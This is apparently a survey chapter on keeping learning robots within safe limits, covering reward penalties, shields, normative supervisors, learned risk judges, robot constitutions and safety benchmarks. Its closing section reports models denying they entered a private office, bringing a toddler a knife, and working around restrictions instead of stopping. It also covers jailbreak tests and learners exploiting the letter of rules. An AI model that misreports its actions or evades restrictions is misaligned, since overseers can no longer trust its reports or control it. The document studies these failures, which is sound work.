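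This is why braking cannot be the only safe fallback for a robot whose patient might choke, or for a train that might catch fire in a tunnel, even if the regulator recognises each situation perfectly.

Ashby's law allows a regulator to be simpler than the world when one response gives the same outcome in many different situations, which is often the case. Collisions are easy to regulate because braking has the same result whether the obstacle is a chair, a cat or a child. Ethical problems have less in common with one another, so a regulator for them needs more responses, such as calling a nurse, leaving the room or fetching water. It also has to work out which response the situation requires, and each response needs its own proof. Proving that a robot can brake in time takes a few lines of algebra, but a proof about lifting a woman from the floor would need a model of her bones.

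## Can a fixed regulator hold a machine that keeps learning?

Many robots acquire their policies by reinforcement learning. The machine tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in the long run. To learn which actions bring more reward, it has to explore by sometimes trying actions with unknown results. Some machines stop learning before they enter service, and others continue. In both cases the designers decide what to reward and the machine learns how to obtain it, so it may learn methods they never considered, including harmful ones.

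Designers usually limit a machine that keeps learning either by subtracting points for bad actions or by adding a shield. A shield is a regulator that removes or replaces actions that are unsafe according to a model of the world.

### Penalties and shields

Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicines and earns points for speed. A shortcut through a ward gains it 10 extra points, but on 1 per cent of trips it runs into a patient and injures them. If the designers subtract 500 points for each injury, the shortcut is still worth

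10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5

points more than the long way round, so the robot learns to take it. With a penalty of 2,000 points, the shortcut is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and the robot learns to avoid it. The break-even penalty is 1,000.

Now suppose the designers use a shield that caps the chance of injury at 0.1 per cent per trip. The shortcut's risk exceeds the cap, so the shield removes the shortcut from the robot's options, even if taking it would earn the robot 10,000 points.

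The penalty needed to deter the robot depends on how much it gains from the shortcut. If the hospital later triples the reward for speed, the robot gains 30 points from the shortcut, and a penalty of 2,000 no longer deters it. A robot that learns on the job also discovers the penalty only by hurting people. It would have to injure several before it could estimate a risk of one in a hundred with any confidence.

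The shield avoids this, but somebody has to know the risk beforehand. If the model estimates the risk at 0.05 per cent, the shield lets the robot into the ward even if the true risk is higher. A cap on risk also permits some harm. If each trip carries a 0.1 per cent risk of injury, the chance of at least one injury over 1,000 trips is about 63 per cent.

One way to avoid guessing the size of a penalty is to treat avoiding violations as a separate objective from the learner's ordinary task. Neufeld (2022) does this in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* and finds that it works whatever the size of the penalty. If the learner always compares expected violations first, even a one-point penalty rules out the shortcut when a safer route exists. But the learner would then also accept any detour, however long, for the slightest reduction in risk.

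Software can also calculate how much weight a robot's ethical rewards need. Dargasz (2025) did this in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* for a simulated robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. The robot should not push people off the bridge, and should rescue anyone who falls into the water. A weight of 0.53 was enough when the robot always started from the same place, but it needed a weight of 3.56 when it could start anywhere, because in one position it was about to complete its delivery and had to turn back for a rescue. A designer who had tested only the usual starting point would have chosen a weight far too low.

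### How to compute a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how software can build a shield for a learning system from a rule and a rough model of the world:

1. The designers write the rule in a logic that can express time, such as "the tank never overflows" or "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds".
2. They write a model of what can happen after each action. It can be coarse, but it must include everything that could happen in reality.
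3. The software combines the two into a game. The machine chooses actions, and an imaginary opponent chooses what the world does next, within the limits of the model.
4. The software finds every state from which the machine can keep to the rule for ever, whatever the opponent does.
5. In operation, the shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of those states.

Their main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learner controls the inflow valve and tries to save energy. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the learner opened the valve at 94 litres, 6 litres could flow in before it could close the valve again, filling the tank. The shield therefore blocks opening above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve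 open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away before a closed valve could be reopened.

The software took less than a second to work out the figures 93 and 4, which nobody had written into the rule, from a game with 602 states. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some world that fits the model.

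The tank's shield accounts for what could happen but not how likely it is, and a cap like the one on the hospital robot needs probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that use probabilities in small simulated worlds, including one where an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. Before training starts, software calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava, and the shield uses a threshold that the designer sets. A single command generates the model from the simulated world, but this works only because that world is itself a program. For a hospital ward, someone would have to write the model and measure the risks.

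Another objection, from *Mechanical Conscience*, is that shields draw a line between allowed and forbidden behaviour, whereas norms such as fairness and privacy are matters of degree. A threshold lets designers choose how much risk to accept, but someone still has to define the event whose risk the shield limits.

### Shields in tests

In a simulated driving task, Alshiekh and colleagues found that a car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car never crashed, and it learned faster. In a grid world with bombs, the shielded learner reached the top score, but a learner with large penalties and no shield did not.

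More recent results show that safety can be expensive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) tests a shield that learns how the machine moves, keeps track of how uncertain that knowledge is, and hands over to a backup controller when necessary. The theory behind it promises a probability of at least 0.98 of staying safe. On a standard task, balancing a pole on a cart, the shield had no cost, and the learner got the full 200 points without a violation. On a variant of the task, the results were very different:

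| Method | Average score | Probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| Shield with backup controller | 30.7 | 1.00 |
| Limits on each change to the policy during training | 152.0 | 0.98 |
| Penalty that training adjusts automatically | 171.0 | 0.81 |

The penalty gave the best score and by far the worst safety. The shield was perfectly safe, but its score was about a fifth of the second method's. The second method also reached a safety level of 0.98, which the shield is guaranteed in theory, but nobody could have relied on that before the test.

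The shield intervened at every step on a simulated hopping robot. The robot stayed safe and earned the maximum 1,000 points for remaining upright, but the backup controller chose all of its actions. A shield can therefore have a perfect safety record while the learned policy contributes nothing.

These experiments all ran in simulation, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves the shielding of real autonomous systems to future work. This limitation matters more for shields than for most software because designers can copy the shield's model from the simulator's code, so the model is often exactly right. Trials on a physical robot or vehicle would test whether designers can build an accurate model without that code.

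### Normative supervisors

A shield computed in advance suits rules that seldom change. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues wanted rules that people could revise at any time, with exceptions and priorities, so they paired a policy that had finished learning with a component that reasons about duties.

Their test was the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze eating pellets and loses if a ghost catches it. After it eats a special "power pellet", the ghosts become scared and the player can eat them for 200 points each. The supervisor imposed a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts. At every move it does the following:

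1. It translates the positions in the maze into logical facts, such as "a scared ghost is within reach to the north".
2. A theorem prover combines these facts with the rules. Moving north would then count as eating a ghost, so moving north is forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the policy picks the best of the rest.
4. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor gives each one a score, the number of rules it keeps minus the number it breaks, and passes on the moves with the highest score.

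A policy trained to hunt ghosts ate 1.7 of them per game without the supervisor and none in 100 games with it. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports a longer test of 1,000 games, in which the supervised player ate 0.043 ghosts per game and still won 90.7 per cent of the time. The paper also proves that the player always has a permissible move unless it is between two scared ghosts or in a dead end with one.

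A shield plans ahead, so it would have kept the player out of such traps where possible. The supervisor evaluates only the next move, but its logs record how each violation happened, and Neufeld and colleagues used them to add a rule against entering the dangerous parts of the maze.

The scoring in step 4 is more worrying, because it gives every rule the same weight. Suppose a care robot can catch a falling woman only by touching her without permission and leaving another patient unattended. Catching her would break two rules and standing still would break only one, so the supervisor would let her fall unless someone had already given the rule about falls priority.

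Other researchers build duties into the learning process. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses penalties to teach norms, including exceptions and duties that arise only after a violation. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses obligations written in formal logic to constrain how the learner improves its policy. A policy trained in these ways can take its duties into account when planning, but people cannot change a rule without retraining the policy.

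### GRACE

GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment, separates reasoning about norms from pursuit of the goal more thoroughly. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that when one policy handles both, nobody can tell which consideration decided an action, or challenge it. They divide the work among three modules:

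- The moral module uses explicit reasons, some with priority over others, to determine which kinds of action are permissible.
- The decision-making module contains the original learned agent. It chooses the concrete action that best serves the goal within the permitted kinds.
- The guard checks that the concrete action really is of a permitted kind, and blocks it if not.

A moral advisor outside the system, such as a committee of experts, reports wrong decisions and gives the reason. The moral module then adds that reason to its store.

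Their running example is a therapy chatbot, which they stress is an illustration, not a recommendation. A patient writes that she is going to the park and will hurt herself. The moral module has a reason to protect private data, and her location is private, so the chatbot does nothing. The advisor objects that the chatbot should have reported the danger. The module then adds a reason to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.

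In the next case, the patient also asks the chatbot not to intervene. The module now has a reason to report the danger and a reason to respect her wish, and neither takes priority. It permits either action, and the decision-making module chooses. If that module decides to call someone, the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

This leaves the hardest moral question to the module that is supposed to pursue the goal. Jahn and colleagues suggest that the module could estimate how great the danger is. That would help, but the division of labour still fails in the cases where it matters most. Referring unresolved conflicts to a person would fit the design better. The evidence for GRACE so far consists of worked examples and small prototypes, and its developers have yet to complete and evaluate a full version.

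Dargasz's bridge robot is a prototype of an earlier version of the design. A simulated judge taught it that rescuing someone takes priority over not pushing someone else off the bridge. In 1,000 test runs, it always delivered its parcel, and it rescued someone in all 631 runs in which someone ended up in the water. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, each time because it was hurrying to a rescue.

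Dargasz compared it with a robot that had a single policy and a calculated weight on the ethical rewards. This robot also made every delivery and every necessary rescue, and it pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still arrive in time. A ranking of duties cannot express that, because it specifies which duty takes priority but not whether the conflict can be avoided.

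The result counts against the claim that separate modules are always better, but the rival had an advantage because the simulated world was completely predictable. The rival had even learned to wait at the spot where a person would fall in. Dargasz points out that the method for calculating the weight does not carry over directly to worlds with an element of chance.

### When conditions drift from the model

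Suppose the hospital robot's longer route carries a risk of 0.05 per cent, so the shield allows it. The hospital then moves its physiotherapy gym to that corridor, and the risk rises to 0.5 per cent. The shield still uses the old figure and keeps approving a route with five times the permitted risk. Learning can also make the shield's risk figures wrong, if the robot finds a faster way of driving that takes it into situations the model describes badly.

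Sometimes the shield's observations contradict its model, as when a burst pipe fills the water tank faster than the model allows. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the machine then wins the game, and the shield permits every action from then on. That makes sense in a proof, which only covers worlds that fit the model. A real machine should instead switch to a safe fallback, because the contradiction is clear evidence that the shield can no longer be trusted.

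The usual remedy is to let the shield's model change too. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) proposes a shield that adjusts to changes in properties the robot cannot observe directly, such as the grip of a floor. Its experiments compare the shield with six other methods on simulated robots, using a setting that lets its safety predictions fail 2 per cent of the time. Many wrong predictions do no harm, so this is not a 2 per cent risk of injury, but it is much weaker than the certainty available for the water tank.

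Cao and Bansal's filter, which became more cautious as its prediction errors grew, is evidence that this kind of adjustment can work, at least for a simulated car on a slippery patch. Neither remedy would help much with the gym, because the robot moves exactly as before and its predictions about its own motion stay accurate. Only the number of unsteady people in the corridor has changed, and someone would have to count them again.

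### When the learner depends on the shield

When a shield replaces an action during training, the designers must decide how to reward the learner. In one version, they credit the action the learner proposed with the reward for the replacement. If the hospital robot proposes the shortcut and the shield sends it the long way round, the shortcut gets the credit for the delivery. Training then does nothing to discourage the robot from proposing the shortcut, and the robot would take it if the shield ever failed.

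Alshiekh and colleagues tried penalising every action the shield has to correct, but they warn that unsafe actions may still remain in the final policy. In one of their grid worlds, the learners with penalties also settled for a worse route, and only a version without penalties found the best one. The researchers conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, with or without penalties. A machine trained this way should therefore stop safely when its shield fails, and not continue on the learned policy alone.

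Training without the shield and adding it afterwards causes the opposite problem. Dargasz set up a world with two bridges, one blocked by a person who never moved. A robot that trained without a shield learned to use the blocked bridge, which was the shortest way. With the shield switched on, it kept trying to step onto that bridge and reached its goal in none of 1,000 runs. A robot that trained with the shield learned to use the other bridge and succeeded in all 1,000.

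A milder form of this occurred in Pac-Man. When Neufeld and colleagues added a rule against eating power pellets, the player's win rate fell to 13.9 per cent, although it could still have won without them. This was partly because the rule created more places where ghosts could trap the player. The policy also did not account for the rule, so it kept recommending the forbidden move, and its second choice was sometimes to stand still.

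The evidence therefore favours training with the shield and keeping it on permanently. The experiments are small, but a difference between 0 and 1,000 successes leaves little doubt that the effect is real.

### When the learner keeps only the letter of a rule

Under the rule discussed earlier, a care robot should not open the curtains while the user is undressed, unless she is highly distressed. A robot rewarded for carrying out requests could learn to upset her so that the exception applies. It would not be breaking the rule, so a regulator that checks only the rule would find nothing to correct.

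Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. One of his examples is a driverless tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It earns more by carrying more passengers, so it waits at the stop until it is late and then speeds.

His remedy is to make the learner responsible for exceptions it brings about. The learner estimates how likely each action is to make an exception apply. If it picks an action that makes an exception more likely than another available action would, it counts as responsible, and using the exception later counts against it. The learner compares its options on violations first, then on exceptions it caused, and on reward last. The most elaborate version also allows for a learner that had a legitimate reason. A tram may wait at a crowded stop to serve more people, but it must then keep to the speed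 limit and make up the time at a quieter stop.

Alcaraz tried this on six examples. A learner that simply pursued reward behaved correctly in one of them. Three versions of the remedy behaved correctly in four, five and all six, and the most elaborate version did best. These results show that the method does what he intended, but he designed the examples to cover the cases in his own definition, and they contain only a handful of states and no element of chance. In a hospital, the robot would first have to learn which of its actions distress people, and it could hardly do that without distressing some of them.

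There is less evidence that learners do this unprompted than one might expect. Neufeld and colleagues tested a rule under which Pac-Man could eat ghosts freely once it had been forced to eat one. In 1,000 games the player broke the rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. The same kind of player had eaten about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games under the plain vegan rule, so the rise from 43 violations to 55 could easily be chance. Most of the other ghosts were ones it was now allowed to eat. Neufeld and colleagues think that the extra points taught the player to get into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. They suggest not letting the learner collect rewards that result from a violation, which is sensible whether or not they are right.

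Dargasz saw a clearer gap between a rule and its purpose. The judge expected the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it. The training signal penalised only actual pushes, so the robot learned to walk onto an occupied bridge and stop just short of the person. Its stored reasons were exactly those the judge had taught it. The fault was in how "do not push" was translated into points, so no check on the reasons would have found it.

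### When updates void earlier proofs

A proof about a learned policy covers only the version it was written for, so engineers have to repeat the proof whenever the robot's learning changes the policy. Shields largely avoid this problem. The guarantee that Alshiekh and colleagues give depends on the rule, the model of the world, and the learner's inputs and outputs, but not on how the learner works inside, so it still holds when the policy changes.

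Other updates do affect the shield. A new gripper gives the robot actions that the model leaves out, and a heavier load lengthens its stopping distance. The effect of a camera software update is harder to notice. The shield relies on that software to detect whether someone is in the corridor, and if a new version misses people in wheelchairs, the shield will apply its rule correctly to incorrect input. After a change to the rules, the shield is valid once the engineers have recomputed it, but the policy may get stuck, as Pac-Man did, until it has trained under the new rules.

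Recomputing a small shield is quick, taking two seconds for the simulated car. The computation grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed, because the software has to combine every state of the model with every state of the rule. Checking that the model still matches the machine takes much longer, since it means measuring braking distances and testing the camera on real people.

Manufacturers could therefore let the policy learn freely but freeze everything the shield relies on, and repeat the checks whenever they change one of those parts. This would work for a robot that learns only which route to take, but not for one that also keeps learning to recognise people, because its shield would depend on a recognition system that keeps changing.

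## Can a machine learn the limits themselves?

A shield works only if someone can define the danger beforehand. The rule for the water tank fits in a sentence, but a general-purpose household robot will meet hazards that nobody has listed. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints, such as keeping a soft toy off a hot stove, not giving peanuts to a person with a nut allergy, and holding a wine glass upright while carrying it. The paper describes these constraints as hard to list exhaustively. A distance sensor is little help with them, because it doesn't distinguish a stove from a shelf that is equally far away.

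Accident records suggest how long the list of rules would be. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) draws on a US system that collects reports of about 500,000 injuries a year from roughly 100 hospitals. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Most accidents resemble earlier ones, but the records also include many rare ones that few rule writers would think of.

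Some designers let the machine learn what counts as dangerous, either from labelled examples or from the text and images used to train a large AI model. They can build the learned judgement into a separate risk score, a model that applies written rules, or the robot's own policy.

### A learned estimate of risk

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* puts a trained model where Arkin's governor had logical formulas. The model is DistilBERT, a small language model, and it reads a description of the robot arm's next task in ordinary English. The governor then works as follows:

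1. DistilBERT estimates the probability p that the task is unacceptable. The probability that it is acceptable is 1 − p.
2. The governor calculates a risk score, R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V. U is 1 minus the larger of the two probabilities, so it is high when the model is unsure. V is the variance of the two probabilities.
3. If R is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose.

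The formula is simpler than it looks. With only two categories, R always rises with p, so a threshold on R is equivalent to a threshold on p alone. The extra terms also have opposing effects, since U is highest when the model is uncertain and V is highest when it is certain. The paper presents the design as combining learned judgement with symbolic rules, but the threshold is the only written rule in its algorithm.

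The developers trained the model on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of conduct labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and held back a fifth of the examples for validation. The model wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable descriptions (22 per cent) and missed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable ones (33 per cent). Overall, it was right about 73 per cent of the time.

The model had also begun to memorise its training examples. As training went on, its error measure fell from 0.62 to below 0.05 on those examples but rose from 0.55 to almost 1.75 on the others. The paper describes this as consistent with a conservative safety filter. But a conservative filter would miss few unacceptable cases, even if it stopped too many acceptable ones, and this one missed a third of the unacceptable cases.

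The robot arm test used simulated task descriptions and no physical arm. This leaves out a large part of the problem, because a description such as "bring her the tea" is the same whether the tea is lukewarm or scalding. The paper assigns such hazards to other controllers, and cameras and distance sensors are planned for later.

### Constitutions for robots

According to Sermanet and colleagues, roboticists who were asked in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws objected that the laws "are in English". The European Parliament made much the same point in its 2017 remark about machine code. Large language models have weakened this objection because they can apply a rule written in English to a situation.

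Sermanet's group at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind calls a set of behavioural rules a constitution when developers write it in natural language and place it at the start of a model's prompt. To check an instruction, the model receives the constitution, a camera image, a description of the robot's situation and the instruction, and must determine whether the instruction breaks a rule. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified this as a violation, identified the fire hazard, proposed turning off the stove first, and cited the relevant rule. People can read and edit such rules without retraining the model.

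People can also write a constitution by hand, but Sermanet and colleagues wanted to cover hazards that the writers might not think of. They had AI models generate the rules from imagined accidents:

1. They start with an ordinary photograph from a camera on a robot or a person doing household and office tasks.
2. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, proposes a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator makes the change.
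3. The vision-language model invents several situations for the new picture and writes desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each. Picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the table.
4. The model also writes rules that would rule out the undesirable instructions, and the researchers assemble constitutions from these rules.

A further step, which automatically amends the rules to make them more nuanced, raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best generated constitution reached 84.3 per cent, higher than with human-written constitutions or no constitution. It still disagreed with people in about one case in six, though some of those disagreements may be matters of taste, because the researchers asked whether an instruction was desirable and not only whether it was safe.

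They also compared constitutions of different lengths. A very short one, such as "do what's best for humanity", relies on the model already being well-intentioned. A long, prescriptive one holds up better if someone has tampered with the model. Even a long constitution doesn't have to list every hazard, because a model can apply a rule about fire to a hazard the rule doesn't mention, which the SLEEC enforcer cannot do. But nobody can prove how the model will apply the rule.

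### The ASIMOV scores

Google DeepMind published its tests as the ASIMOV benchmark, and Jindal and colleagues released a second version in September 2025 with 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images. Each image comes with a physical limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and the model has to point to objects that the robot can safely handle.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of the time, identified the most likely injury in 92.3 per cent of written scenarios on average. The best score for judging how an action would affect the risk was 74 per cent. When the scenario was a video, accuracy in recognising risks fell by 40 points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude. On the images, the best model broke the stated limit in 38.6 per cent of cases and the worst in 75 per cent. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse.

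Newer models are far better. Google launched Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's actions, in July 2026. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, sets out the safety figures from the launch:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
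| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The weakest model in the table was built for robots, and its successor replaced it after only about three months. Robotics training evidently doesn't make a model safe unless the developers also work on safety.

ER 2 came with another test, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the test measures whether a model refuses tasks that break the robot's limits, triggers a protective stop in an emergency, keeps the robot from tasks it probably can't do, and asks a person when an instruction is unclear. The last two are important for the care robot, because asking the nurse is often the best response to a case that no rule covers. Utomo notes that Google's launch post gave no scores for this test.

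The latest addition, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out in November 2026 and consists of requests that disguise a dangerous action as a harmless one. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8 and 73.5 per cent for what appears to be the same comparison. In both reports, the failure rate fell more than twentyfold between ER 2, a model from July, and Gemini 4 Argon, which was in use in November.

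However, a household also needs to know whether the robot carries out safe requests, because a robot that refused every request would score 100 per cent for resistance to dangerous ones.

### What 98 per cent means in a working day

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a care-home robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99 per cent reliability would make 100 mistakes a day. A similar calculation applies to a learned judge in such a robot.

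Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. The judge catches 98 per cent of the dangerous actions and wrongly stops 2 per cent of the safe ones. Of the day's 10,000 actions, 10 are dangerous and 9,990 are safe. The judge makes

0.98 × 10 = 9.8 correct stops and 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200 needless ones.

Fewer than 1 stop in 20 is therefore justified. In general, if r is the share of actions that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous actions the judge catches and f the share of safe actions it wrongly stops, the share of stops that are justified is

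rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

When danger is rare, f matters much more to this result than c. The table applies the same calculation to the example, to a judge with far fewer false alarms, and to the error rates of the neuro-symbolic governor:

| Judge | Catches | Wrongly stops | Correct stops | Needless stops | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 98% | 2% | 9.8 | 200 | 0.2 |
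| Fewer false alarms | 98% | 0.1% | 9.8 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Neuro-symbolic governor | 67% | 22% | 6.7 | 2,160 | 3.3 |

The governor looked much better in its own test, where 73 per cent of its stops were correct, because 46 per cent of the descriptions in the test were unacceptable. In a home where 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 1 stop in 320 would be correct. Test sets usually contain a large share of dangerous cases, since researchers would otherwise need an enormous number of examples. Test scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a system would stop needlessly in daily use.

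A robot working round the clock with the example judge would stop about every seven minutes. Staff would soon get used to dismissing the stops, including the justified ones. Some needless stops would also do harm, such as halting while holding a woman halfway out of her chair. Raising the threshold for stopping would reduce needless stops but let more dangerous actions through. The judge already misses one dangerous action every five days, so a fleet of 1,000 such robots would carry out 200 a day.

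A second judge could re-examine only the stopped actions. If it had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, needless stops would fall from 200 to 4, and correct stops only from 9.8 to 9.6. But two models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, as the several versions of Cao and Bansal's simulated car did on the slippery patch. A person would make different mistakes from a model, but would have to answer about 210 queries a day.

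### Training the policy to respect limits

Developers can also try to train a robot that seldom proposes a dangerous action. Many new robots run on a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. Some add a stage like the one that makes chatbots safer, in which the model learns from people's preferences between outcomes. This stage is difficult for robots because each outcome takes a physical trial, and a bad trial can break things or hurt someone.

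*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids many of those trials by letting the policy practise inside a video world model. The model predicts what the camera would see after each action, then uses that prediction to estimate task progress and the likelihood of a collision. The robot can therefore learn from predicted collisions instead of real ones, but it will learn the wrong lesson wherever the prediction is wrong.

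Training also needs a way to balance the task against safety. The usual method gives the policy a budget d for its expected safety cost and maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

The penalty weight λ rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under. This automatically adjusted penalty did worst on safety in the earlier test of shields. One weakness is that the budget limits only the average cost, so safe tasks can offset harmful ones. If d allows 0.1 collisions per task, a policy that hits a person once in every ten tasks is within budget.

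*ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces this trade-off with an idea from control theory called reachability. In its standard form, it gives each state s the value

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of the safety margin)

V is the smallest safety margin the robot will have if it behaves as safely as possible from now on. It is negative once the robot can no longer avoid an accident, even if the robot has not hit anything yet. *ShieldVLA* learns an estimate of V from camera images. Training rewards progress on the task when the estimate indicates that the robot is safe, and teaches the robot to recover when it is near the safety boundary. A vision-language model scores the images against a written rubric, so nobody has to label each dangerous moment by hand.

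Across five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* cut the total safety cost by an average of 57 per cent compared with SafeVLA, an earlier training method, and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. Improving safety therefore need not make a robot worse at its task. But the method did not eliminate the safety cost, and a learned model produces the rubric's scores. Despite its name, *ShieldVLA* trains the policy and does not provide the guarantee a shield can, that the robot will avoid a given action.

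A small amount of training can make a model much better at respecting physical limits. Jindal and colleagues took a model from the Gemini Robotics family and added 200 images with physical limits to its training. The examples taught it to list every object in the picture and mark each one as allowed or not before answering. A second round of training penalised any answer that pointed to a forbidden object. The model then broke the limits less often than any of the leading models they had tested, its reasoning was half as long, and its general accuracy at pointing to objects did not change significantly.

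One of their examples shows a climbing rope, part of which is smoking from friction. Under the prompt, the robot must not touch anything hot from friction, and the model must point to items that meet this limit. Before the extra training, the model correctly identified the smoking section as dangerous but then pointed to it, because it had misread the request as asking for items that broke the limit. Afterwards it pointed to the metal clips and the cool rope. The model already had the relevant knowledge about friction but lacked a reliable procedure for applying it.

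*VLSA* (2025) raises the main objection to relying on training, arguing that safety learned through rewards is a soft objective. No explicit mechanism enforces a boundary while the robot is working, so its conduct depends on whatever the network outputs. The paper proposes adding a separate layer that needs no training and applies explicit constraints to the robot's actions, which would bring back a regulator between the policy and the motors.

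### Judgement about meaning above physical limits

Developers now tend to combine these methods. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how Google's ER 2 watches the video feed, plans the steps of a task and hands the movements to a separate vision-language-action model. It can also halt a humanoid robot when someone comes near and restart it once the area is clear. Google combines such AI safeguards with traditional physical safety measures, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026).

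Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up.

Each kind of safeguard suits a different kind of decision. In one test, ER 2 had to identify when something important happened in a video, such as when a cup was full enough to stop pouring, and it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot moving at 2 metres a second covers 1.9 metres in that time, but the earlier braking calculation required it to stop within 0.7 metres. Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google announced in November 2026, also runs on remote servers, which adds a delay. Braking therefore belongs in a simple physical layer, which cannot tell peanuts from raisins but works at full speed whatever the planner is doing.

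This exposes a weakness in the cheese comparison. If the planner wrongly sends the robot towards a person at speed, the physical layer can still stop it. But if the planner gives peanuts to someone with an allergy, the robot can hand them over without breaking any limit on speed or force. For hazards that depend on meaning, the learned layer may be the only protection.

Google warns that the feature for stopping near people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport, which would presumably rule out the care robot. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that researchers tested older models, all of which failed. The researchers similarly advised against letting a language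 model be the only system controlling a robot, particularly in care, industry or the home.

Developers are also trying to make the learned layer work during a movement, not only before it. Gemini Robotics 2.5 includes a method that reviews the robot's reasoning while the robot acts. According to Infobae, safe completion of tasks rose by 33 per cent with obstacles nearby and by 43 per cent with people nearby. This measure is more informative than a refusal rate because a robot that stops needlessly does not complete its task.

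### Whether learned limits hold in use

A model may respect a limit in training and break it in deployment, either because it does not recognise the situation or because it does and acts anyway. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when given written descriptions of the scenarios, but often did not when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenarios. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

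Bhamidipaty and colleagues mainly blame the models' poor understanding of their surroundings, which more training on why toddlers should not have knives would do little to improve. The 30 per cent figure shows that a written test can make a robot look much safer than it is, but it is not an estimate of how often such failures would happen in a home, because the researchers designed the scenarios to expose them.

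Another result from the same study is harder to explain by errors in perception. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. A regulator that reviews conduct afterwards should therefore use sensor records rather than the model's own account. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) also reports that Anthropic's models sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping, though these were software agents, not robots.

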